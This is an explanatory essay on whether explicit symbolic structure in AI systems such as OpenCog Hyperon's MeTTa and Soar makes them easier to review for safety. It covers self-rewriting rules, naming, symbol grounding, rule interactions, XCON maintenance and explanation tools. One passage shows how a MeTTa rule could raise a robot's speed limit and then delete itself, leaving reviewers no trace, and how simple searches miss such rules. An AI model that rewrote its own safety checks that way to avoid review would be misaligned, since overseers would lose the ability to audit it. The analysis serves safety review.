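The history of how MOSES found the program is much less useful. It consists of random changes and discarded candidates, and it shows that the collar rule scored well on the table but gives no reason to expect it to work elsewhere. MOSES can also produce a collection of programs. If a system combines the votes of a hundred of them, a reviewer can easily read each one but will have trouble predicting the combined result.

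### Programs stored as Atoms

*Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a program in MeTTa, Hyperon's language, as a set of rules for rewriting the graph.

The most common kind of rule uses an equals sign, which means that MeTTa can evaluate the left side as the right side. It doesn't work in the other direction. The AGI Manual, an unofficial guide, gives this example:

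```
(= (double $x) (* $x 2))
```

To evaluate `(double 5)`, the interpreter searches the AtomSpace for a rule whose left side matches. It finds this one, puts 5 in place of `$x`, and gets `(* 5 2)`, which is 10. The interpreter looks up rules as it runs, so a program's behaviour depends on which rules the AtomSpace contains at that moment.

Here is a small program that checks a robot arm's speed against a limit:

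```
(= (max-speed) 10)
(= (allowed $v) (< $v (max-speed)))

!(allowed 20)                             ; False

!(remove-atom &self (= (max-speed) 10))
!(add-atom &self (= (max-speed) 100))

!(allowed 20)                             ; True
```

The interpreter evaluates lines that start with an exclamation mark and stores the others as rules. `&self` is the AtomSpace that holds the program. The `allowed` rule is the same before and after the change, but a speed of 20 goes from forbidden to permitted. A reviewer who read the first two lines would predict the first result correctly and the second one wrongly. *Atomspace Interaction*, a page in the documentation for MeTTa's standard library, also shows `remove-atom` deleting an equality rule from `&self`.

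In this example a person typed in the change, but a stored rule can make it too:

```
(= (speed-up)
   (let $done (remove-atom &self (= (max-speed) 10))
      (add-atom &self (= (max-speed) 100))))
```

Any program that evaluates `(speed-up)` now raises the limit. A rule could also replace `allowed` or delete itself after use. If the rule deleted itself and no log was kept, a reviewer who later looked at the AtomSpace would find the new limit but no sign of the rule that set it.

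Forgetting to delete the old rule causes a different problem. If several rules match, MeTTa can return several results, which is useful for exploring different lines of reasoning. With both limits in the AtomSpace, `(allowed 20)` returns both False and True. If the program driving the arm moves it whenever any result is True, the old limit no longer has any effect.

A reviewer can use the command `get-atoms` to list everything in an AtomSpace, including any rules the system has added. The reviewer can also search for rules that change other rules, but a simple search can miss some. For instance, the pattern `(= $head (remove-atom &self $old))` finds only rules whose right side begins with `remove-atom`, so it misses `speed-up`, whose right side begins with `let`. A program could also assemble a deletion command while it runs, so that the complete command doesn't appear in any stored rule.

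### Protecting a rule from the program

MeTTa stdlib describes `remove-atom` as taking two inputs, an AtomSpace and the Atom to remove. Neither is a permission, so by default nothing distinguishes the speed limit from a fact that the program should be able to change.

MeTTa's types offer limited protection. A programmer can declare types for symbols, and the interpreter checks them automatically when it evaluates expressions that use those symbols. This can ensure that a speed limit is a number, but it won't catch a limit of 100 that should be 10.

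The check is safer in compiled code. MeTTa has "grounded" symbols, which refer to software outside the graph. A rule can call this software but can't rewrite it by editing Atoms. If the builders put only the number 10 in compiled code, a program could still replace `allowed` with a rule that never looks the number up, so the whole check has to be in the code that drives the arm. This makes the check more like Soar's decision procedure, but for that check alone, the builders give up some of the flexibility MeTTa was designed for.

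Goertzel compares two definitions of graph rewriting that treat deletion differently. Suppose a rule deletes the Node "mouse" while the AtomSpace still contains "cats eat mice". Under the single-pushout definition, the Links attached to the Node are deleted with it, even if the rule doesn't mention them. Under the double-pushout definition, a rule can delete a Node only if it also explicitly deletes every attached Link. The second definition is better for a reviewer, who can see everything a rule will delete by reading the rule. Goertzel's approach works with either definition, and his article only outlines a formal definition of MeTTa.

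### Why OpenCog's designers want self-rewriting

In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel recalls that as a young man he thought it "absurd" to encode by hand all the knowledge that human-like thought requires. He wants the system to learn most of it. MeTTa is meant to express both the learning algorithms and what they learn, so that in principle a system could improve both.

Goertzel also intends Hyperon to pursue both goals it represents explicitly and goals that arise implicitly from the way it organises itself. He accepts that this self-organisation could make one goal disappear and another emerge. A reviewer can print out and read an explicit goal, but an implicit goal may not exist as a separate Atom, in which case the reviewer would have to infer it from what the system does.

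### What works and what is planned

Rewriting a rule, as in the speed-limit example, is an ordinary feature of MeTTa, but a system that improves its own code in useful ways is still a goal. The 2023 overview *OpenCog Hyperon* lists self-modification and self-improvement of the codebase among the project's prospects and describes the software as still in progress. The developers' code repository, TrueAGI's *hyperon-experimental*, called the software "active pre-alpha", meaning it hadn't reached its first test release.

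That release, Hyperon Alpha 1, came in November 2025. According to Robotics and Automation News, SingularityNET and its partners in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance presented it at Web Summit in Lisbon. IT Brief UK reports that it includes improved versions of the AtomSpace and MeTTa. In the alliance's announcement, Goertzel, who heads both SingularityNET and the alliance, describes Hyperon as a place for researchers to experiment and says "there is still work to be done".

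Goertzel was more confident in an interview with DL News, where he said that the release turns "AGI architecture" into something people can deploy. The interviewer described the MeTTa engine as "production-ready", which doesn't fit well with the name Alpha 1, since developers normally use "alpha" for early versions they expect to change. Goertzel's own words in the announcement are probably a better guide to how mature the release is.

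Soon afterwards, Goertzel published a white paper that combines Hyperon with PRIMUS, a design for a complete artificial mind. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) reported on it on 2 December. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a third-party summary, lists its main parts. Together with the release announcements, these accounts give a rough picture of the project:

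| Part | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MeTTa | Writing programs that the AtomSpace can store | In Alpha 1 |
| AtomSpace | Storing knowledge and programs | Improved version in Alpha 1 |
| MORK | Making the AtomSpace faster and letting many processes use it at once | Goertzel presents it as usable with Alpha 1 |
| DAS | Spreading an AtomSpace across many computers | Goertzel presents it as usable with Alpha 1 |
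| PRIMUS | Guiding goals and the discovery of patterns | Proposed architecture in the white paper |
| QuantiMORK | Storing a neural network's numbers inside the AtomSpace | Method described in the white paper |
| Self-improving code | Letting the system improve its own software | A prospect in the 2023 overview |

Almost all of this information comes from the developers or from short news reports of their announcements. It is good evidence of what the project includes, but much weaker evidence of how well the parts work, especially together.

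QuantiMORK could make an AtomSpace considerably harder to review. According to Knowt, the white paper describes two ways to add neural networks to Hyperon. One leaves an existing network outside, and Hyperon treats it as another space that programs can query. The other, which includes QuantiMORK, puts the network's numbers in the same storage as the Atoms. A reviewer who listed everything in an AtomSpace could then find, among the readable rules and facts, large blocks of numbers that are no easier to interpret than those in any other neural network.

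## The safety argument from explicit structure, and whether names carry meaning

People who argue that explicit structure makes AI safer usually call such systems "transparent". The word covers several properties that don't always come together. Four of them matter for the argument:

- Readable: a person can tell what a stored item means.
- Faithful: the item a person reads is the one that drives the behaviour.
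- Predictable: a person who has read the items can say what the system will do.
- Verifiable: a person can prove that a stated property holds in every run, under stated assumptions.

Laird's original blocks-world program shows the differences. Suppose a programmer adds a comment at the top of the file saying "This agent never moves block C." The comment is readable but not faithful, because Soar ignores comments and the agent still moves C. The rule that proposes moves is both readable and faithful, because Soar produces its proposals by matching that rule. But someone who has read the rule still can't predict the agent's first move, because Soar picks among the proposed moves at random.

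A prediction can also be reliable without being provable. The agent takes 45 moves on average, and the chance that it needs more than 1,000 is far below one in a million, so it is reasonable to bet that it will finish within 1,000 moves. Nobody can prove that it will, because nothing prevents Soar from moving A onto B and back to the table forever.

The reverse also happens. The agent's rules propose moving a block only if it is clear, which guarantees that the agent never pulls a block out from under another, even though its next move is unpredictable. A neural network's weights are faithful because they produce the output, but nobody can tell what a single weight means.

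### Five premises

The claim that explicit structure makes a system easier to reason about for safety needs five things to be true:

1. The stored structure drives the behaviour.
2. A reader can tell what each item means.
3. From the items, a reader can work out what the whole system will do.
4. People can prove safety properties of the system, and these properties stay true as the system changes.
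5. The system can do the work for which people would otherwise use a neural network.

A reviewer can judge a system by its stored structure only if that structure drives the behaviour and people can tell what its items mean. The argument also needs the premise about usefulness, because a safer design protects nobody if people can't do their work with it and use a neural network instead.

Prediction and proof can partly replace each other. Someone who has proved that a robot arm never moves while a person is within reach doesn't need to predict each of its movements.

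### The case for explicit structure

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. A test with ten equally qualified people shows that the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it does this. A learner built on decision trees or Bayesian networks (graphs that record how the probability of one thing depends on others) is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", so an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas.

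A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to a verdict. The auditor can follow a rejected applicant's path and quickly find the question about addresses. But the tree contains nothing about race, so the auditor also has to know who lives in those areas to understand what the question implies. The example is hypothetical, and a machine learned the tree, so it supports readable structure in general but is little evidence for writing that structure by hand.

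Luke Muehlhauser set out the wider claim in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He calls it a "common view" that logic-based systems "are typically more transparent than statistical methods". He quotes a 1988 work by Galliers, who argues that logic's great advantage is its precise semantics, which means "there can be no ambiguities of interpretation" and anyone can check the statements for contradictions. In ordinary computer code, she argues, important properties are often implicit in the whole program, so nobody can study them one at a time.

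Nusser, another of Muehlhauser's sources, says that engineers in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when the networks do very well on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will do well on every possible input. This is the best reason for wanting explicit structure, since people who can read a system's rules may be able to learn how it will handle inputs that nobody has tested.

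Muehlhauser describes the common view in order to question it. He asks whether it holds for very large rule sets, whether "logic-based" is the right category, and how much of a system's transparency comes from the software people use to inspect it. His essay is good evidence of what people in the field believed in 2013, but he doesn't try to show that they were right.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who give one of the clearest statements of the advantage of readable structure, don't expect readers to predict what a very capable system will do either, and rely more on proof. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, or it would have played no better than they did, but they had good reason to expect the moves to lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think people would similarly have to verify what a general AI is trying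 to do, because its specific actions "may not be predictable apart from its safety".

OpenCog's main designer, Ben Goertzel, gives two other reasons for optimism, neither of which depends on anyone reading Atoms. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, introduces him as someone who thinks AGI is more likely to benefit people if its development is open and decentralised. In the interview, Goertzel says that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it starts out "kind of nasty", but admits that he hasn't quite managed to convince himself. He also lists rule-based expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, among AI's dead ends.

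### Whether the stored rules cause the behaviour

A thermostat turns the furnace on when the temperature falls below 70 degrees and off when it rises above 70. Its behavior fits that rule, but the rule isn't stored anywhere inside it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad uses this example to distinguish following an explicit rule from merely behaving in accordance with one. By his definition, a symbol system manipulates tokens according to rules that are themselves tokens in the system.

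Soar's rules meet this definition, as a simple test shows. The agent with a rule against putting anything on the cracked block C keeps moving A on and off B. If we delete only that rule and restart the agent with all three blocks on the table, it puts B on C, so the rule was a cause of the old behaviour.

A readable description of a neural network would fail this check. MIRI's essay mentions work by Taylor on extracting rules from neural networks so that researchers can analyse them for safety. Deleting an extracted rule doesn't change the network's behaviour, and the network may depart from the rule on an untested input. The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer raises a similar doubt.

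The AtomSpace passes the check less often than Soar. Its facts do nothing until a program queries them, so deleting one may not change the system's behaviour. A Soar rule whose conditions never hold is also idle. An idle item mostly wastes a reviewer's time, unless it is a prohibition that somebody relies on. Anything outside the readable items that affects behaviour is a worse problem, because the reviewer won't find it by reading them.

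### What acts from outside the rules

Numeric preferences are one such influence. Suppose a robot's rules leave "drive slowly" and "drive fast" equally acceptable, but learned numbers make "drive fast" more likely. Someone who reads the rules' conditions learns only that both are allowed. However, Soar uses the numbers only to choose among operators that have passed every filter, so a reviewer can ignore the numbers and check whether every operator that could pass the filters would be acceptable.

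The attention values in OpenCog Classic had no such limit, since a low value could keep a decisive fact out of PLN's reasoning. To rule that out by reading, a reviewer would have to consider what PLN might conclude from every selection of the relevant facts, and twenty facts allow more than a million selections.

Perception matters more than either, at least for robots. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Soar agent that controls a robot arm above a table of foam blocks. The robot seems to date from about 2012. Separate software divides the picture from an overhead camera into objects and labels each one's colour, size and shape. The agent's rules receive only these labels. The agent then sends commands such as "pick up this object", and a separate controller calculates the arm's movements.

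Soar's rules choose the command, but they don't determine whether the object on the table is a block or what path the arm takes to reach it. If the object were mislabelled, the agent would apply its rules exactly as written to the wrong thing. The arm could also knock over a glass on the way, even if the agent followed every rule. The premise that stored structure drives the behaviour is very well supported for the choice between commands, but it doesn't cover how objects are labelled beforehand or how the arm moves afterward.

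### The renaming test

A reader can tell what each rule means only if the names in it are informative. The Soar manual says that names, apart from a few that the architecture creates for itself, "have no meaning to the Soar architecture", and that the programmer has to choose suitable ones and use them consistently. There is also no built-in relationship between objects in working memory and objects in the world.

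Here is the rule against using cracked blocks, where the final `~` is Soar's sign for a "prohibit" preference:

```
sp {prohibit*cracked-destination
   (state <s> ^operator <o> +)
   (<o> ^name move-block
        ^destination <y>)
   (<y> ^cracked yes)
   -->
   (<s> ^operator <o> ~)}
```

And here it is again with random strings in place of every name the programmer chose:

```
sp {g1
   (state <v1> ^operator <v2> +)
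   (<v2> ^g5 g7
         ^g4 <v3>)
   (<v3> ^g9 g2)
   -->
   (<v1> ^operator <v2> ~)}
```

The words `state` and `operator` stay because Soar itself uses them. In a larger program, numbers would have to stay too, since Soar compares them and does arithmetic with them. The replacements have to be the same everywhere, so the other rules must use the new strings and the camera software must report a crack as `g9 g2`.

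If the names are replaced consistently, both programs make the same moves whenever their random choices are the same. A reader of the second version can still prove, in the same way as before, that Soar will never select a g7 operator whose g4 has the value g2 for g9. But nothing in the rule shows that g9 stands for a crack or that the rule protects anything, so the reader can't see why the proof matters.

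The rest of the program wouldn't show whether it controls blocks or something else. The renamed program would describe three cloth bags equally well, if each bag can hold one other bag and only an empty bag may be moved. "A is in B" then behaves just like "A is on B", the floor replaces the table, and a torn bag that mustn't hold anything replaces the cracked block. The bags have the same 13 arrangements as the blocks. To find out which the program controls, someone has to look at what the camera is pointing at.

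Plausible but wrong names are more dangerous than random strings, because a reader who sees a random string at least knows that they don't understand the rule. Suppose somebody updates the camera software so that it reports hairline scratches as `cracked yes`, and real cracks under a new attribute called `damaged`. No rule has changed, and the prohibition still looks correct, but the agent now refuses to use scratched blocks and puts things on broken ones.

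The test also partly answers Muehlhauser's question about how much of a system's transparency depends on the tools for inspecting it. Names are one of those tools. They come with the program, but Soar would run just as well without them.

### Hopeful names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott applied the same test to his own field. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names that imply a program has abilities nobody has shown it to have. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

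In a summary that shares the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine writes that such names record what programmers would like a program to do, when they should record what it does. McDermott admitted that he had chosen names this way too. He spent three pages on the name "is a", which many knowledge bases use for the link between "cat" and "animal".

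In OpenCog, for example, the name InheritanceLink may lead a reader to expect that a system storing "a cat is an animal" will apply to cats what it has stored about animals. It will do so only if some other software reads the Link and draws the conclusion, as PLN once did. The name is the same whether or not such software is present.

Names like these appear throughout the descriptions of both architectures. Soar's "episodic memory" is a store of snapshots, and OpenCog Classic's "attention" was a budget of artificial currency. Mitchell accepts that experts often use such terms as shorthand, but thinks the terms can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

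A rule that lets a robot lift only objects marked `^safe yes` gives protection only if the marked objects are in fact safe to lift. If another rule adds `^safe yes` to everything that weighs less than 2 kg, the robot will lift a small open bottle of acid. To judge the first rule, a safety reviewer has to trace the attribute back to whatever creates it, and should probably do so most carefully when the name is reassuring.

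Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of the criticism in his essay *Truly Part of You*. He uses McDermott's example of a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two labels. Replacing the names with random strings gives `G1071(G1072,G1073)`, which could just as well be about hamburgers or apples. He argues that the program could not regenerate the English names if they were deleted.

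He then asks whether the knowledge itself would come back after deletion. A program that only stores "seven plus six is thirteen" can't recover it until a person types it in again, but a program that can add recovers it at once. Soar can recover only some of its knowledge. If something deletes the triple saying that block C is clear, the elaboration rule can derive it again from the positions of the blocks. If someone deletes a chunk, the agent reaches the same impasse, repeats the search and, if chunking is on, learns the rule again. A hand-written rule and the English word "cracked" are both lost until somebody writes them again.

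### What the reviewer needs from a symbol

Harnad's version of the problem starts with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols the learner doesn't understand. Someone who speaks another language might manage by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as people have done to decipher ancient scripts. But someone with no language could never get started, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He calls this the symbol grounding problem.

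Adding facts to an AtomSpace wouldn't settle what its names mean. If "cat" has a thousand Links to "animal", "fur", "mouse" and so on, the Links rule out many interpretations of "cat", but each one only connects it to another label.

McDermott, Yudkowsky and Harnad were mainly attacking the idea that a program understands something because its symbols have familiar names. A safety check can work even if they are right, because only the reviewer has to understand the symbols. A smoke alarm has no concept of fire, but people trust it because it goes off when there is smoke. Similarly, `^cracked yes` can protect people if the reviewer knows what it stands for and the camera reliably creates it when a block is cracked. Reading the rule doesn't show whether the camera does this.

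Defenders of symbolic AI usually reply that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answers that making the right connection is nearly the whole problem. He proposes detectors, probably neural networks, that learn which features of the sensory input distinguish one category from another. The simplest symbols would name those categories, and the system would build the rest from them in the form "an X is a Y that is Z".

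### Teaching a Soar robot what "red" looks like

The robot arm described by Mohan and colleagues does something quite close to this, but uses a simpler method in place of the neural network. The agent starts with some information about parts of speech, but no knowledge of the adjectives, nouns, prepositions and verbs it will learn. A person teaches it by typing messages and clicking on blocks in a live picture.

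Suppose the instructor types "Pick up the red triangle" before the agent has learned "red". The agent finds no entry for the word in semantic memory and reaches an impasse, so it asks the instructor. The answer gives it an example block, and the perception software records the block's average amounts of red, green and blue as a point in a space of possible colours. After a few examples, one region of that space has its own internal symbol, such as R43, and the agent stores the link between "red" and R43 in semantic memory. The next time it gets the command, it can use the word to look up R43 and then find the blocks that the perception software has labelled R43.

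The agent learns a preposition like "right of" as a combination of basic spatial tests, such as whether two objects line up along an axis. It learns a verb like "move" as a sequence of actions it can already perform, such as picking up and putting down. Chunking turns that sequence into rules.

This answers the renaming test well. R43 was already a meaningless label, so renaming it would lose nothing. A reviewer who finds it in a printout can put blocks of different colours under the camera and see which ones get the label. The perception software connects the label to the world, and that connection doesn't depend on the choice of names.

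The English word is less dependable. Mohan and colleagues point out that an instructor could teach the agent to connect "red" with a shape instead of a colour. If the instructor used "red" for triangles, a ban on picking up red blocks would apply to triangles of every colour, and someone reading the ban could not tell. Even with an honest instructor, what the agent counts as "red" depends on the examples it was given.

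Grounding also moves part of the meaning out of the rules. The perception software gives a new block the label of the nearest stored examples, with closer examples counting for more. A reviewer could list those examples, but could not get such a list from the weights of a neural network. However, no rule defines the boundary between red and orange. The reviewer has to look for it by testing blocks, which gives evidence only about the colours tested. Explicit structure was attractive because testing has this weakness.

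The experiment also used easy words, since each block had a single colour and a shape with a distinctive outline from above. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want a general AI's actions to have consequences that are "not harmful to humans", and "harmful" doesn't correspond to any region of a colour space. A programmer could build the word up from simpler ones, as Harnad suggests, perhaps by defining harm as contact with a person above a certain force, which a sensor can measure. The rule "never cause harm" would then be readable, grounded and faithful, but it would still permit the robot to hand someone the acid, because doing so needs no forceful contact.

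## Whether reading the rules shows what the whole system will do

Someone who understands every rule in a system still has to work out what the rules do together. Suppose a hospital has a Soar robot that delivers medicine at night and also controls the corridor lights. It normally drives slowly. Two of its rules are:

- If it is after 10 p.m., turn off the corridor lights.
- If the camera reports no person in the corridor, prefer driving fast.

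With only the first rule, the robot drives slowly in the dark. With only the second, the lights stay on and the camera detects anyone in the way. With both, the robot drives fast through a dark corridor where its camera can't detect people.

The order of events matters too. If a nurse is walking ahead of the robot at 9:59, the robot follows her slowly. When the lights go out a minute later, the camera stops detecting her and the robot speeds up.

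A reviewer can find many interactions by searching for shared names. If one rule marks objects `^safe yes` and another lifts objects marked that way, a search for "safe" finds both. The corridor rules share no names. One sends a command to the lights and the other reads the camera, so they interact only through the physical corridor. To find this interaction, the reviewer has to remember that cameras need light, which neither rule mentions. Once somebody notices the problem, it is easy to fix by making the second rule also require the lights to be on.

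### Counting the combinations

A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5,000 rules form 12,497,500 pairs. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 17 years to check them all. The same rules form about 20.8 billion groups of three. These counts leave out the order of events, and ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million orders.

These figures overstate the job, because most pairs of rules don't interact. Inside Soar, one rule can affect another only by changing something in working memory that the other tests, or by creating preferences that compete with the other's. A program could list the pairs that do this, and in a well-organized agent the list should be far shorter than 12 million. The list would still have gaps, because a general-purpose rule that gets the name of the attribute it writes from an operator could affect almost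 anything, and because connections through the outside world, like the one in the corridor, would be missing.

Some predictions hold however many rules an agent has. For example, Soar never selects a prohibited operator, and checking what could bypass a particular prohibition may involve only a small part of the program. A reader is therefore much more likely to be able to establish a few chosen facts about a large agent than to foresee its behaviour in general.

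### Digital's 6,200 rules

The best-known test of a large rule base took place at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. DEC's customers chose from a long list of components, and some orders contained parts that wouldn't work together or lacked essential ones. John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon built a rule-based program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON, to check the orders and work out where each part should go in the cabinets.

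According to *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, the version delivered in 1980 had about 750 rules. It had about 1,000 by the time DEC's own staff could maintain it, and 2,500 by the time Polit wrote. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 12 changed rules per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME.

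The rate at which rules change makes it hard to review a system once and then trust it. If half the rules change in a year, about three quarters of all pairs of rules will include at least one changed rule, so even a reviewer who had managed to check every pair would have to check most of them again.

Much of this change happened because staff had to update XCON whenever DEC offered new options, so the rate alone is not evidence that the rules were working incorrectly. Wright (1993) reports a similar rate, with 40–50% of the product knowledge changing each year, and calls the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid the approach's most serious drawback.

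Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They explain that rules in large rule-based systems are hard to understand and modify because the function of each rule usually isn't well specified. A maintainer could read what a rule did when it fired, but not why it was there or what else relied on it. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* describes the same problem in general-purpose rule systems of the period. Programmers could easily add rules one at a time, but new rules "invariably affected the prior performance of the system".

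People also needed a good deal of training to read the rules. According to Polit, the engineers who first took over XCON were mostly not AI experts, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for people who would maintain such systems.

Despite all this, XCON was a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports 80,000 orders processed by 1986, an accuracy of 95–98% and estimated savings of $25 million a year. If that accuracy held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders had mistakes. DEC could presumably tolerate that, because a wrongly configured computer costs money and somebody can usually fix it, but few people would accept a similar error rate from a robot that has to avoid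 people.

XCON's history is only partly a guide to Soar. XCON ran on a system that picked one matching rule at a time, so whether a rule fired could depend on which other rules happened to match. Soar fires all matching rules together, which removes that source of surprises. Soar's creators, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, built R1-Soar to do part of XCON's task. They reported that it covered about 25% of what R1 (XCON's original name) did, at a time when R1 had 3,300 rules. They stopped there because that was enough to show they could extend it to the whole task if the effort was worthwhile. They were testing whether Soar could do an expert system's job, so the project gives no evidence on whether a full version would have been easier to maintain.

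Evidence from other rule bases is limited. Bench-Capon and Coenen found surprisingly little research on maintaining knowledge-based systems, and most of it concerned formal consistency checking. Such a check would find nothing wrong with the corridor rules, because they don't contradict each other.

### Grouping rules by purpose

Programmers can organise a large program so that a reviewer has fewer pairs of rules to check. If 5,000 rules are divided into 100 groups of 50, and rules in different groups can affect one another only through a few declared connections, the reviewer has 122,500 pairs to consider within the groups, about 1% of the original number. For the 4,950 pairs of groups, the reviewer only has to check the declared connections.

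Yen and colleagues built a system called CLASP to make this kind of organisation easier. In CLASP, a rule's action only names a job, such as "display the car's status". Separate pieces of code, called methods, do the job in different circumstances. One method might warn about low tyre pressure and another about low brake fluid. A maintainer can then see a rule's purpose from the job it names, and can change the methods without touching the rule.

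Several methods may apply at once, so each job has a list of filters to choose among them. By default, CLASP first removes any method that the programmer has declared less preferable than another candidate. It then removes any method that is less specific than another. One method is more specific than a second if the second applies whenever the first does. CLASP works this out by itself, so a programmer can write a general method and add exceptions later.

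Yen and colleagues argue that explicit filters make the rules more predictable than the hidden conventions of older systems, and this seems right. However, if two methods pass the first two filters, the last default filter picks whichever one the programmer defined most recently, and nothing in either method shows that the choice depends on this order.

CLASP also draws conclusions from definitions, so a reader has more to keep in mind. In one example, a method applies to anyone with a child who both is a college graduate and owns a car. The stored facts are that John is a "successful father" and that his child Angela has a car. The facts don't include a degree for Angela, but the method still applies to John because another part of the program defines a successful father as one whose children are all college graduates. Someone who read the method and the facts but not the definition would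 wrongly predict that the method doesn't apply.

The evidence that CLASP helps comes from a simple example, and Yen and colleagues don't report using it to maintain thousands of rules. Bad organisation can also make a system hard to understand, even when the system is small. In a report from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 1997), researchers used a clustering tool to show the structure of a relatively small but badly organised expert system.

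Soar rules already fall into groups to some extent, because most of them propose, evaluate or apply a particular operator. Good programmers keep to these groups out of habit, but Soar doesn't enforce them, and any rule can test anything in the state. In the hospital robot, a careful programmer would probably put the rule for the lights and the rule for driving in separate groups, and a reviewer who trusted the grouping would be even less likely to compare them.

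### Watching a large Soar agent

TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft, is probably the best example of a Soar agent with thousands of hand-written rules. Jones, Laird and colleagues described it in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999), when it had more than 5,200 rules. Its agents could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions, talk to one another and to human controllers, and accept new orders in flight. In a 1997 training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War, they flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break.

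The exercise is good evidence that 5,200 rules can work together well enough to be useful. It provides little evidence about whether anybody could have predicted the agents' behaviour from the rules. Developers of a program like this learn how it behaves mostly by running missions and asking people who know the job whether the behaviour looks right, although readable rules were supposed to make such testing less necessary.

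Explicit rules do make the tests more informative. Soar can print a trace that lists each operator it selects and each rule that fires. If a simulated pilot turns the wrong way, a developer can find the turn in the trace and see which rules caused it. The trace is exact, and it includes interactions between rules that the developer did not anticipate.

Relying on traces has two problems. First, they are long. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes more than 1.7 million in 48 hours, so people mostly read a trace after something has visibly gone wrong. Second, a trace records only what happened. A week of traces from the hospital robot's day shift would contain nothing worrying, because the lights never went out during those shifts.

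### Asking the agent why

W. Lewis Johnson tried to save people from having to read the trace by having the agent explain itself. His system, Debrief, described in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994), worked with a simulated fighter pilot built in Soar. After a mission, a person could ask why the pilot had taken a certain action or held a certain belief.

Debrief explains a pilot's decision by experimenting rather than looking up a prepared answer. It recalls the situation in which the pilot made the decision, then replays the decision with parts of the situation changed to check whether the pilot would still have decided the same way. Only the parts that alter the decision when changed were reasons for it, and changing them also shows what the pilot would have done otherwise. The agent learns to recognise similar situations in which the same reasons would apply, so it needn't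 repeat all the experiments next time.

Suppose a pilot fires a missile at an enemy plane. Debrief might replay the decision with the plane out of range, with the plane unidentified, and with a different fuel level. If the pilot holds fire in the first two cases but fires in the third, the decision depended on range and identification but not on fuel.

This works much better than asking a system to describe its own motives, because the answer comes from running the rules that made the decision. Unlike a trace, it also lets a reviewer test situations that haven't happened yet, and the reviewer could test hundreds of them before a robot leaves the laboratory.

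The answers are limited by what the agent represents. If somebody asked the hospital robot why it drove fast, a system like Debrief could replay the decision with the camera reporting a person, find that the robot would have slowed down, and conclude that it drove fast because the corridor was empty. That correctly explains the decision, but the corridor wasn't empty. Turning the lights back on in the replay would make no difference unless the replay also simulated what the camera would then see. Whoever is asking has to suspect the camera to ask the right question.

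### Experiments with human readers

Debrief, traces and well-organised rules help only if people make good use of clear information about a system. Arguments about transparency often take this for granted, but two groups of researchers tested it several years ago on models far simpler than a Soar agent.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model, a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a number and added up the results. Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Some could see the formula, while others saw only its inputs and its answer. The models made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from what people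 could see.

People who saw the formula with only two features were better at predicting the model's answers, which supports the case for readable systems. But seeing the formula didn't make people follow the model's advice more closely when that would have helped them. It also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the most likely reason is information overload, with people paying less attention to the apartment because they were busy with the formula.

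The second result is more worrying for a safety reviewer. Predicting what a system will do is a separate skill from noticing that it is about to do something wrong, and in these experiments seeing the formula improved people's predictions but made them worse at noticing errors. A reviewer who works through the hospital robot's speed rule may correctly predict that the robot will drive fast and still not think about whether the lights are on.

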